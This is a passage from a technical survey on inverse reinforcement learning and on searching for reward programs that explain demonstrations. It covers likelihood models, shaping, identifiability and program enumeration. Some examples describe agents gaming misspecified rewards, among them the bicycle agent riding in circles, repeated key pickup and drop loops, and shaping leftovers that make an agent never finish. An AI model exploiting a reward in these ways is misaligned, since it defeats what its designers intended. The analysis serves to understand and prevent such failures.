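where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, and the sum $Z$, called the partition function, runs over all possible trajectories. (If chance affects what happens after an action, the formula also needs the probabilities of those outcomes.) A run that earns 1 more than another is $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely. Under program A, the likelihood of T1 is $e/(e+1+1) = 0.576$. Under B it is $e/(e+e+1) = 0.422$, and under C it is $e/(e+e^2+1) = 0.245$.

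The likelihood ranks D above C, which is reasonable because a program that predicts no particular behaviour explains T1 better than one that predicts behaviour other than T1.

It also makes the size of rewards meaningful. If A gave a reward of 10 for the goal, the likelihood of T1 would rise to 0.9999, although the best behaviour would be the same. In this model, a large reward implies that the expert rarely makes mistakes. Many authors separate reward size from the expert's carefulness by writing $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$, where a larger $\beta$ describes a more careful expert. The observer then has to fix $\beta$ or infer it too.

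Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles over twelve weeks. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 states and learned 22 weights for features such as road type, speed and turns. They then gave the model the start and end of trips it had not been trained on. Its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for a margin-based method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The improvement is statistically significant but not large, and the features came from people who already knew what drivers care about.

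A third model in that comparison scored 77.3%. It assigns probabilities to single actions rather than whole runs, with each action's probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the best return the agent can get after taking that action. The two models can disagree even with the same reward function. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first road. The model of whole runs gives each route a probability of one third. The model of single actions gives each first road a probability of one half, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. This difference comes only from the layout of the roads.

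### A classifier that tells expert from agent

One can also train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from an agent's. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, alternates between two steps. The classifier $D$ learns to output the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1 - D)]$$

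and the agent then trains to get high values of $D$. The best possible classifier outputs $p_E/(p_E + q)$, where $p_E$ and $q$ are the probabilities of the behaviour under the expert and the agent. If the agent chooses among the three runs at random, the classifier gives T1 a value of $1/(1+\tfrac13) = 0.75$ and the others 0. Once the agent copies the expert perfectly, the classifier can do no better than 0.5 on everything the two of them do. It has trained the agent, but it no longer contains a description of the task.

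Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, keeps the reward by building it into the classifier. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) had set out the underlying idea for whole trajectories:

$$D_R(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau \mid R)}{p(\tau \mid R) + q(\tau)}$$

with $p(\tau \mid R)$ as in the maximum-entropy model. A reward program fits into this formula as easily as a network does, and the score of a program is how well the resulting classifier does. With the random agent, A scores −1.12, B −1.25, D −1.39 and C −1.49, the same order as before. The fitness function of GRACE, Sapora and colleagues' system, likewise depends on comparing expert trajectories with others.

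### A prior that favours short programs

The Bayesian approach multiplies the likelihood by a prior probability for each program. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for rewards in general, with the model of single actions as their likelihood. For programs, a natural prior halves the probability with each extra symbol:

$$P(R \mid \tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) \;\propto\; 2^{-\text{length}(R)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\tau_i \mid R)$$

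Suppose the four programs have lengths 3, 3, 4 and 1. The posterior probabilities after $n$ demonstrations of T1 are then:

| Program | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The empty program D leads after two demonstrations, and A overtakes it at the third. A is two symbols longer than D, which adds two bits to its total. Each demonstration adds $-\log_2 0.576 = 0.80$ bits under A and 1.58 under D, so A saves 0.79 bits per demonstration and needs three to offset the two extra bits.

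This calculation treats the expert's choices as independent each time. Three recordings of a deterministic controller in the same grid are one demonstration, and counting them as three would make the posterior too concentrated. The prior also depends on how the grammar's designer chose its symbols. A language with a single symbol for "reward every pickup" would shorten program C and so raise its prior probability.

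The posterior gives the probability of every candidate program, while a search that returns only its best program leaves out how uncertain that choice is. After three demonstrations, B still has a probability of 0.18, and someone who sees this can look for a run that distinguishes A from B.

### What each score costs

With three possible runs, you can work all of this out by hand. In a real environment, each score depends on what else the agent could have done, and finding that out is itself a planning or training problem.

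Unless the expert's whole policy is known, checking the optimality condition means finding the best return any policy can get under the candidate program. The likelihood needs $Z$, a sum over all trajectories. With DoorKey's seven actions there are about 282 million action sequences of just ten steps. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the end of the run, computing for each state the total weight of all the ways to continue:

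$$Z_s = \sum_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{R(s)} Z_{s'}$$

This takes about as much work as planning, requires the rules of the environment, and must be repeated for every new program. If the program has memory, as a reward machine does, the sweep has to cover every combination of state and node.

In large environments the usual substitute is sampling. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a family of methods including GAIL and AIRL draws trajectories from an inner policy $q$. The estimate of the partition function is then

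$$Z(R) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{q(\tau_i)}$$

This works if $q$ often visits the trajectories with the highest reward under $R$, because these dominate the sum. Changing the reward changes which trajectories these are, so the inner policy has to train further. The classifier methods retrain the agent for the same reason. When the reward is a neural network, it changes only a little at each update, so the agent can adapt. In a program search, one edit can switch from rewarding the goal to rewarding every pickup, and an agent trained for the first may be useless for judging the second. If each candidate took ten minutes of training, 10,000 candidates would take about ten weeks.

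The compute that Bayesian methods need grows in proportion to the number of samples they draw. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) greatly reduces the compute per step by exploring the values of actions and computing the reward from them, which is easier than computing values from a reward. This approach doesn't work well for reward programs, because most tables of values correspond to rewards that no short program produces.

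Program searches therefore often replace the set of all trajectories with a fixed pool of expert and negative trajectories, which cuts the time per candidate to milliseconds. If the pool lacks T2, programs A, B and C all give T1 a likelihood of $e/(e+1) = 0.731$, and only the prior separates them. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) treats the choice of non-optimal trajectories as the main difficulty of such methods. It generates new ones for the pool and adjusts their weights. A program search can do something similar by occasionally training an agent on the current best program and adding its runs to the pool, which would add T2 if C were the best program.

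### Rewards that no demonstration can separate

A better pool would separate A from C. Other pairs of programs fit equally well however much data the observer collects.

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant preserves the optimal policies, though it changes the likelihood if $\beta$ is fixed. Adding a constant to every step also preserves the optimal policies if all runs last equally long, but DoorKey runs vary in length because reaching the goal ends them. With an extra 0.1 per step and a discount of 0.99, stalling for a hundred steps is worth 6.3, while reaching the goal is worth 1.

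A much larger family comes from rewarding changes in a potential, which is known as potential-based shaping. The slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. The shaping theorem identifies which added rewards cannot cause this problem.

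**Theorem.** Let $\Phi$ be any bounded function of the state that is zero wherever a run ends, let $\gamma < 1$, and let

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Then every policy $\pi$ satisfies $V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$ in every state $s$, where $V_\pi$ and $V'_\pi$ are its expected returns under $R$ and $R'$. So the two rewards rank all policies identically and have the same optimal policies.

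**Proof.** Add up the extra rewards along the first $n$ steps of any trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

All the terms in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the run has ended, $\Phi(s_n) = 0$. If it goes on forever, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero. Either way the return changes by exactly $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the run began and not on anything the agent did. Taking the average over the trajectories of $\pi$ gives the result. ∎

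For tasks that end, a short argument also shows the converse, that no other addition is safe in every environment. Suppose an extra reward $F(s,s')$ does not have this form. The only potential that could account for the last step of a run is $\Phi(s) = -F(s,\text{end})$, so for some states $s_1$ and $s_2$ the sum $F(s_1,s_2) + \gamma F(s_2,\text{end})$ must differ from $F(s_1,\text{end})$. In an environment where the agent can go from $s_1$ to the end either directly or through $s_2$, the extra reward therefore favours one route by some amount. If the original reward favours the other route by half that amount, adding $F$ reverses the right choice. If $F$ also depends on the action, two actions that lead to the same state give the same contradiction.

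In DoorKey, let $\Phi$ be 0.3 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The agent gets 0.297 for picking up the key, −0.3 for dropping it and −0.003 for each step it carries it. A pickup followed by a drop has a discounted return of $0.297 - 0.99 \times 0.3 = 0$. Plain rewards of 0.3 and −0.3, without $\gamma$, would give the agent a net gain of 0.003 each time it picked up and dropped the key. The potential must also be zero when a run ends. Otherwise, an agent still holding the key when the step limit cuts off the run keeps a leftover bonus.

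Adding this term to a program changes the total reward of every run from the same start by the same constant. The likelihood is identical, so only the prior separates the two programs, and it gives the plain one a higher probability because it is shorter. The longer program may be much better for training. If $\Phi$ equals the best achievable return from each state, the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that even shifting the potential by a constant affects how fast an agent learns, depending on its initial estimates. A fitness that measures only how well the program explains the expert does not measure these differences in training.

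Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what remains undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data. If the expert chooses actions by the softmax rule above, with a known $\beta$, its policy determines the reward up to shaping and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. A perfect expert reveals less than one that sometimes makes mistakes, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much, and it never visits states that it has reason to avoid. The reward in those states can be almost anything, as long as the steps leading there don't become attractive. For instance, a perfect expert's DoorKey demonstrations fit penalties of 0.1 and 50 for dropping the key equally well.

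Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will work in the same environment, because all the remaining rewards have the same optimal policies there. In a different environment, their optimal policies can differ. In DoorKey, toggling a locked door without the key never opens it, so a program can assign any reward to opening the door without the key and still fit the behaviour perfectly. In a building with a faulty lock, the door could open without the key, so that reward could affect what the agent does. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, the learned reward can be arbitrary wherever an action has different results in the two environments.

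*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping which is harmless at one discount generally isn't at another. For example, $\Phi$ might be 10 while the agent holds the key. If someone computes the shaping at a discount of 0.99 but trains the agent at 0.9, a bonus of $0.09 \times 10 = 0.9$ is left over for every step the agent ends with the key, so the best policy is to keep the key and never finish.

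A small language removes some of these alternatives. A program that rewards pickups does so in every grid, including those the expert never saw, whereas a table of rewards could reward them in one grid and penalise them in the next. The language can't remove every alternative because different reward machines, for instance, can be policy-equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same optimal policies. Demonstrations in several environments narrow down the alternatives more than further demonstrations in the same one.

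### What an agent wants and how badly it plans

So far we have assumed that the expert is competent, apart from some noise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It models a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to recover both $p$ and $R$.

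Any reward at all is compatible with any policy, because some planner maps the one to the other. The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, but that lets in some unwelcome candidates:

- The reward is zero, and the planner follows $\pi$ whatever the reward.
- The reward is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 otherwise, and the planner greedily takes the best next step.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner always takes the worst next step.

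Each of these three pairs is only slightly more complex than the policy. Every compatible pair generates the policy, so none can be much simpler than it, and these three are close to the minimum. If $(p, R)$ explains the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that flips the reward's sign before planning. In DoorKey, the expert either wants the goal and plans well, or hates the goal and does the opposite of what would serve that preference, which takes a negation or two more to describe.

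Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the minimum. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people's judgments of what counts as a mistake vary with their culture and with the order of the questions. They present this as a conjecture. If it holds, a search for the simplest explanation of human behaviour will return a degenerate one.

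The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. Showing that the reasonable pair is complex doesn't show that anything simpler generates the same behaviour. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest way to generate it may well be to write down what people want and how they try to get it. In that case, the degenerate pairs would contain the reasonable one as a component and be slightly longer. The same kind of argument would seem to prove that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics, since one can always replace them with a list of everything that happens.

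The comparison with physics is limited because physicists can make predictions without caring how a theory divides into parts. Here the division matters, because two pairs that predict identical behaviour can recommend opposite actions to a machine meant to help. The objection also leaves the sign problem unsolved. If the flipped pair is five bits longer, it starts with 1/32 of the original's probability and keeps that ratio however much of the person's behaviour we observe, because both pairs predict it equally well. Whether 1/32 is low enough depends on what the machine is about to do.

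Talking is also behaviour, so using a statement such as "I should be exercising instead of watching television" as evidence of what someone wants requires an assumption about when people's words reflect their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they cannot be learned from observation alone, and they think a few simple ones might be enough.

### When the demonstrator is nearly optimal

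Most work on reward programs starts with one of these assumptions, that the expert plans well apart from random slips. This fixes $p$ and leaves only $R$ to find, which removes most of the problem.

The reward −A gives −1 for reaching the goal. If the planner can be chosen freely, −A explains T1 as well as A does. If the planner is fixed to the maximum-entropy model, the likelihood of T1 under −A is $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+2) = 0.155$, and each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of A by 3.7. Fixing the planner also counts against the zero reward, program D, which lost to A at the third demonstration. Armstrong and Mindermann can pair the zero reward with a planner that produces T1 regardless, but a noisily rational agent with no reward chooses at random.

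This score doesn't rule out a reward for imitating the expert's policy, since an agent that maximises that reward behaves just like the expert. In a small language that can't call a planner, a program for this reward has to list what to do in each situation, so it is usually far longer than one that checks whether the agent reached the goal. In unrestricted Python, it can be a few lines that run a planner and reward the agent for choosing the same actions.

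Anyone can check that a machine expert trained on a known reward is nearly optimal. For people, that assumption may fail in a way that doesn't show in the data, because habitual mistakes don't average out as random slips do. Suppose a demonstrator wants only to reach the goal but, out of clumsiness, produces T2 in a share $q$ of the runs. The average log-likelihood is $-0.551 - q$ for program A and $-0.862$ for B. Once $q$ exceeds 31%, B fits better, and more demonstrations only strengthen the wrong conclusion. At 50%, even C, which rewards the loop, fits better than A.

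### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Some researchers model particular mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning or hyperbolic discounting, which gives disproportionate weight to the near future. This helps if the model includes the biases people actually have. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that the behaviour of non-exponential discounters leaves a form of the shaping ambiguity, with a formula that depends on how the agent handles the inconsistency in its preferences over time.

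Others ask someone to rank the demonstrations. A common model gives the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

$$\frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)} + e^{R(\tau_2)}}$$

If T1 is ranked above T2, that ranking has a probability of 0.73 under program A, 0.5 under B and D, and 0.27 under C. Calculating these probabilities involves no planning, so the method suits a search over thousands of programs. It also works with poor demonstrations, as long as they are ranked accurately.

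Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of how people err. For each demonstrator $k$, someone states an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible return. A reward is feasible if it respects every limit:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_k, R) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

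Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink. With a separate reward for each state and action, the constraints are linear and a standard solver handles them. Kim and colleagues prove that the set approaches the rewards that make the true best policy optimal if a mixture of the demonstrators comes close to that policy. More surprisingly, they prove the same when the demonstrators are all poor but together rule out every seriously wrong reward.

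They tested both in a 20×20 grid with 20 one-way portals, over 20 random maps. They measured error as how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the recovered reward, so 0 is perfect. In the first test, the $k$-th demonstrator knew $k$ of the portals. As the number of demonstrators grew from 1 to 20, the error fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while a maximum-entropy method's error fell from 0.594 to 0.330. In the second test, each demonstrator knew a single portal and ignored the rest. The error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum-entropy method's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the pooled behaviour, most of which ignores any given portal.

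A third test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems that require five tools, with demonstrators who each knew one tool. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average. The maximum-entropy method did so 32% of the time, worse than the 50% a constant reward would get.

These environments suit the method because the demonstrators make mistakes only because of what they don't know. The limits $\epsilon_k$ are also hard to provide in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. Constant rewards satisfy any limit, just as program D passed the optimality test, so the feasible set always contains them. To avoid choosing one, Kim and colleagues select the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately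 bad policy, such as taking random actions.

The same test works on a reward program without a linear solver. One round of planning finds the best return possible under the candidate program, and subtracting each demonstrator's return from it gives that demonstrator's shortfall. Checking twenty mediocre demonstrators therefore takes little more computation than checking one good one, but every program in the search still needs its own round of planning.

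## Enumerate or sample programs from a grammar

Given a grammar and a scoring function, the simplest search generates every program the grammar allows, smallest first, and keeps the one with the best score. If there are too many to list, the search can sample programs at random or use a trained model to choose which to try first. These methods come from ordinary program synthesis, and most apply to reward functions unchanged. Pruning duplicates needs more care, because two programs can return the same rewards on every demonstration and still train very different agents.

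### From the smallest program up

Bottom-up enumeration keeps a bank of finished programs and builds larger ones out of them. *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) traces the technique to Transit and Escher, two tools from 2013. For tests built from six predicates with "and" and "or", it works like this:

1. Put the six predicates in the bank.
2. Join each program in the bank to every program in the bank, itself included, once with "and" and once with "or".
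3. Discard new programs that duplicate an old one, and add the rest to the bank.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until time runs out.

Each test becomes a candidate reward, such as "1 when the test is true and 0 otherwise", which the search then scores.

After the first round, step 3 leaves 36 of the 78 formulas of depth one. It removes 12 that join a predicate to itself, as in "A and A", and one from each of 30 pairs that differ only in order. The reduction grows with each round, because later programs contain earlier ones. With 36 programs in the bank, the second round gives at most 36 + 2 × 630 = 1,296 programs, instead of 12,174 without pruning.

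A top-down search starts from the outline of a program and fills in the details. Most of the programs it handles are incomplete and can't run, so it can use only weaker checks for duplicates (*Program Synthesis with Best-First Bottom-Up Search*, 2023).

Many searches go through programs from most to least probable instead of by size. Each grammar rule has a probability, and a program's negative log probability is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the rules that build it. The searches go through programs in increasing order of this sum. With the length prior from the previous section, every symbol adds one bit to the sum.

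This order also gives a stopping rule. A program's total is the bits needed to encode it plus the bits it needs to explain the demonstrations, and the second part is never negative. In the three-run DoorKey example, after three demonstrations, the program that rewards reaching the goal totals 3 + 3 × 0.80 = 5.4 bits. No program of six or more symbols can have a lower total, so the search can stop once it has tried all shorter programs.

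Older searches of this kind slow down as their list of pending candidates grows. *Eco Search* (Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2024) describes one that takes no longer to generate the millionth program than the first few. This search solved 12% to 70% more tasks than its predecessors on two standard benchmarks, one for list programs and one for string programs.

### When two programs only look the same

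Synthesisers usually discard more programs than logic alone would justify. They run each new program on the example inputs and discard it if an earlier program gave the same outputs. Researchers call two such programs observationally equivalent.

Suppose a DoorKey expert picks up the key, opens the door and walks to the goal, still holding the key. With three predicates, its run contains only four kinds of state. The last column shows a state that the expert never visits:

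| Test | Start | Has key | Door open | At goal | At goal without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| holding the key | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| door open | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| at the goal | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| holding the key and door open | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| holding the key and at the goal | no | no | no | yes | no |

On the four recorded states, the fourth test matches the second and the fifth matches the third. Every combination of the three predicates with "and" and "or" matches one of the originals on these states, so the enumeration stops with three programs in its bank, even though the predicates and their combinations include 18 logically distinct programs.

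In ordinary programming by example, if the language contains a solution, a search with this pruning still finds one of equal or lower cost. Matricon and colleagues explain that replacing part of a program with an observationally equivalent part leaves the program's output on the examples unchanged. This is enough because the examples are the whole specification.

Demonstrations only partly specify a reward, which must also be correct in the states that the trained agent reaches. If the demonstrator wanted the key delivered to the goal, the search has kept the shorter test, "at the goal", and discarded the correct one. An agent trained with the shorter test as its reward has no reason to keep the key.

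In the same way, pruning can keep a reward program that the agent can exploit by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. If the language has a single symbol for a pickup, a program that rewards every pickup is shorter than one that rewards only the first. The program that rewards only the first has a higher full maximum-entropy likelihood, but pruning removes it before the search scores either program.

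Ordinary synthesis has a similar problem with languages in which variables change as the program runs, because part of a program may run on states that are not among the examples. *The SemGuS Toolkit* (2024), which describes software for such languages, treats how to prune bottom-up search for them as an open research question.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) provides evidence that differences outside the data matter in practice. It examined rewards learned from people's preferences. Some looked very close to the true reward on the training data, but optimising them led the agent into situations outside that data, where the learned reward was too high.

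More demonstrations from the same expert may not help separate the candidates. Murjani and Patel (2026) prove in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* that if two models of an environment with memory give the same probability to everything a certain policy can produce, data from that policy never changes the odds between them. In one of their examples, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after each late delivery, so the planner's records can never show whether lateness would have persisted into that period. In another, the policy visits every state of the model and the data still can't separate the candidates.

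Murjani and Patel also give an algorithm that follows two models in parallel through all the pairs of states they can reach. It either certifies that the policy's data can't distinguish the models or returns the shortest experiment that would. Certifying a case with about a million pairs took 4.65 seconds. Reward machines are automata too, so a similar procedure should find the shortest run on which two of them give different rewards, although Murjani and Patel tested theirs only on models of environments.

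The safest way to prune reward programs is to merge only those that are logically equivalent. A compromise is to compare programs on many more states than the expert visited, including states from random agents and states generated at random in a simulator. A search can also list the discarded programs alongside the one it keeps, so that someone can check for differences that matter before training an agent. These lists grow quickly, because a larger program has all the alternatives of its parts.

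### Skipping programs that cannot win

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, found a way to save work without merging anything. Their rewards are specifications, which give 1 to a trajectory that satisfies them and 0 to any other. If a share $s$ of the demonstrations satisfies a specification, and random actions satisfy it with probability $r$, its score is

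$$s \ln\frac{s}{r} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-r}$$

provided $s$ is at least $r$. When every demonstration satisfies the specification, this is just $\ln(1/r)$. A specification that random actions satisfy half the time gets 0.69, and one that they satisfy 1% of the time gets 4.6. The condition on $s$ matters because a specification and its opposite would otherwise score the same.

Counting how many demonstrations fit a specification is quick, but finding $r$ took 0.4 seconds on average. A stricter specification is never easier to satisfy by chance, so if two specifications fit the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter one scores at least as well, and the search can skip computing $r$ for the looser one. The search starts from the strictest specifications and works towards looser ones, computing $r$ only when a specification fits more demonstrations than all of its immediate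 predecessors.

One test of this search used a grid where a robot had already been given the rules to reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. The search had to infer one more rule from five demonstrations, which was to dry off before recharging if the robot had stepped in water. It found exactly this rule in about 95 seconds, after computing $r$ for 172 of the 930 specifications the grammar allowed. This was about 5.5 times as fast as trying them all.

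Preferring strict specifications is safe only when the language is limited. If the grammar could list whole trajectories, the preferred specification would be "do exactly one of these five runs".

Checking every pair of specifications for implication is hard in a very large language. For such languages, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) instead turns learning from demonstrations into a series of problems with labelled examples, such as finding a small automaton that accepts some trajectories and rejects others.

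### A random walk over programs

A Markov chain Monte Carlo search walks from program to program and spends most of its time on the good ones. It treats a program as a syntax tree. In the tree for "holding the key and at the goal", for instance, "and" is the top node and the two predicates hang below it. Each step has three parts, as *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) describes:

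1. Choose a node of the current tree at random.
2. Cut off everything from that node down, and grow a replacement by applying the grammar's rules at random.
3. Move to the new program with the probability below, or else stay with the old one.

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the demonstrations and $n$ is the number of nodes. If the grammar's probabilities also serve as the prior, they cancel out of the formula, because the second step already favours probable programs. In the long run, the walk visits each program in proportion to its posterior probability.

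In the three-run example, one program rewards every pickup and another rewards the goal. If their trees are the same size, then with one demonstration the walk always accepts a move from the first to the second, because the likelihood rises from 0.245 to 0.576. It accepts the reverse move 42% of the time. With ten demonstrations, it accepts the reverse move about once in 5,200 attempts. More data therefore makes the walk more likely to get stuck, especially when it can get from one good program to another only through bad ones.

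*Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (2018) shows how much sampling this can take. In a Bongard problem, the solver must find a rule that separates six pictures from six others. The sampler accepted rules with a few mistakes to keep the walk moving, then discarded those samples at the end. It ran six separate walks per problem. Each walk discarded at least the first 100,000 steps, then kept every tenth step until it had 50,000 samples, for a total of at least 3.6 million steps per problem. At a millisecond per candidate, a reward search of 3.6 million steps would take an hour.

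The rule probabilities also need care because they determine how large the trees grow. If a node becomes "and" or "or" with probability $p$ and a predicate otherwise, a tree has $1/(1-2p)$ nodes on average when $p < 0.5$. At $p = 0.4$, the average is 5 nodes. Above $p = 0.5$, some trees never stop growing.

Robotics researchers have sampled task specifications from demonstrations this way. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) keeps the walk manageable by restricting it to temporal-logic formulas that state what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order. For DoorKey, such a formula could require picking up the key, opening the door and reaching the goal, in that order. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same template but also learns from runs labelled unacceptable.

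### Learned proposals

A model trained on earlier problems can help decide which programs to try first. In the *Eco Search* experiments, a neural network predicts the probability of each grammar rule for the task at hand, and these probabilities guide the order of enumeration. DreamCoder, which *Schema* (2026) summarises, learns a search policy together with a library of reusable program parts, so that a long program in the original language becomes a short one when written with the library.

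*BabyTheorist* (2026), a benchmark for working out the rules of a world from observation, uses a trained policy to guide a beam search, which keeps the eight best unfinished programs at each step, for up to 17 steps. The search accepts a finished program only if it reproduces every example output, and breaks ties in favour of the shorter program. A reward search would have to replace this exact-match check with a fitness score.

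Training data for such a model also takes more computation to generate when the programs are rewards. In ordinary synthesis, you can make a training example by drawing a random program and running it on some inputs. For rewards, each example pairs a random reward program with the behaviour of an agent that maximises it, so each one needs its own round of planning or training.

### Guessing the game from the player's shots

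Davidson, Todd and colleagues, who had collected the toy-room games, later tested whether reward programs can be used to infer a player's goal. Their 2025 conference paper, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, uses a two-dimensional game similar to Angry Birds. The player chooses the power and angle of a launch, and the ball flies among bins, shelves, conveyor belts, portals and other objects.

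Participants invented a scoring game for each of five levels, described it in words, assigned points and recorded at least six attempts at it. Each level had a full and a simplified version. After exclusions, 394 goals remained. A language model drafted a program for each goal, and the researchers checked and corrected the drafts. For the inference test, they dropped goals with fewer than six demonstrations or fewer than two nonzero scores, which left 354.

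Because each attempt is a single launch, the researchers could score everything a player might do. Power goes from 1% to 100% and angle from 0° to 359°, which makes 100 × 360 = 36,000 launches. For each program, the method works as follows:

1. Score all 36,000 launches and normalise the scores.
2. Smooth the scores with a Gaussian kernel of size 23 and standard deviation 0.951, so that launches close to a successful one share some of its credit.
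3. Turn the smoothed scores into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1.243, which makes a launch $e^{1/1.243} = 2.2$ times as likely for each extra unit of score.
4. Add up the log probabilities of the player's recorded launches.

The guess is the program with the highest sum. Smoothing allows for imperfect aim, and participants scored lower on games in which a slight error loses many points (a correlation of −0.52 with their average score). The fitted kernel is narrower than its size suggests. If the standard deviation is in steps of power or angle, a launch one step away has 58% of the central weight, and one three steps away less than 1%.

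The researchers chose the three settings that made the recorded launches most probable. On 53 held-out goals, the average negative log probability was 9.609, compared with 10.49 if every launch were equally likely. The correct program therefore made a typical recorded launch about 2.4 times as probable as uniform chance would. One launch provides only weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over six launches.

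In the main test, the method had to use one player's demonstrations to identify that player's goal among two to eight candidates for the same level. The researchers drew 200 random sets of goals for each level version and each number of candidates. The method did better than chance for every number of candidates, and it did so on all ten level versions when there were four candidates. It was still far from perfect, perhaps partly because it assumes players are trying for the highest score, whereas some may have deliberately shown a range of outcomes.

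The test shows that these programs carry information about a player's goal, but not that a search could find them, because the method only chose among candidates that people had already written. The method also used no prior, so it treated strange and common goals as equally likely in advance. Davidson and colleagues leave open-ended synthesis, with a prior learned from their data, to future work.

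Their game would be a good place to try it. The physics doesn't depend on the goal, so one set of simulated launches per level is enough to test every candidate program. If two programs agree on all 36,000 launches, no agent limited to those launches can make them differ on that level, so it is safe to merge them there, though they could still differ on another level.

### Proposing goals from what the agent has done

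*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studies inference without a list of candidates. In its Block Words task, an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. The blocks can spell 145 to 807 English words, depending on the scenario.

Their algorithm completes partial words and then checks whether the completions make sense. If "i" goes on top of "nk", a model of letter sequences may suggest "pink". If "t" then goes on top of "p", "pink" still looks like a natural completion of "ink", but someone spelling it would hardly have buried the "p". At each step the algorithm proposes new words, simulates how an agent would plan to spell them, and gives each new word $g$ the weight

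$$\frac{P(g,\ \text{all states and actions so far})}{Q(g \mid \text{latest state and action})}$$

The numerator measures how well the goal explains the whole history, and dividing by the proposal probability $Q$ corrects for words that are proposed too often. The algorithm keeps words from earlier steps and updates their weights. It then resamples the collection, so unlikely words tend to disappear.

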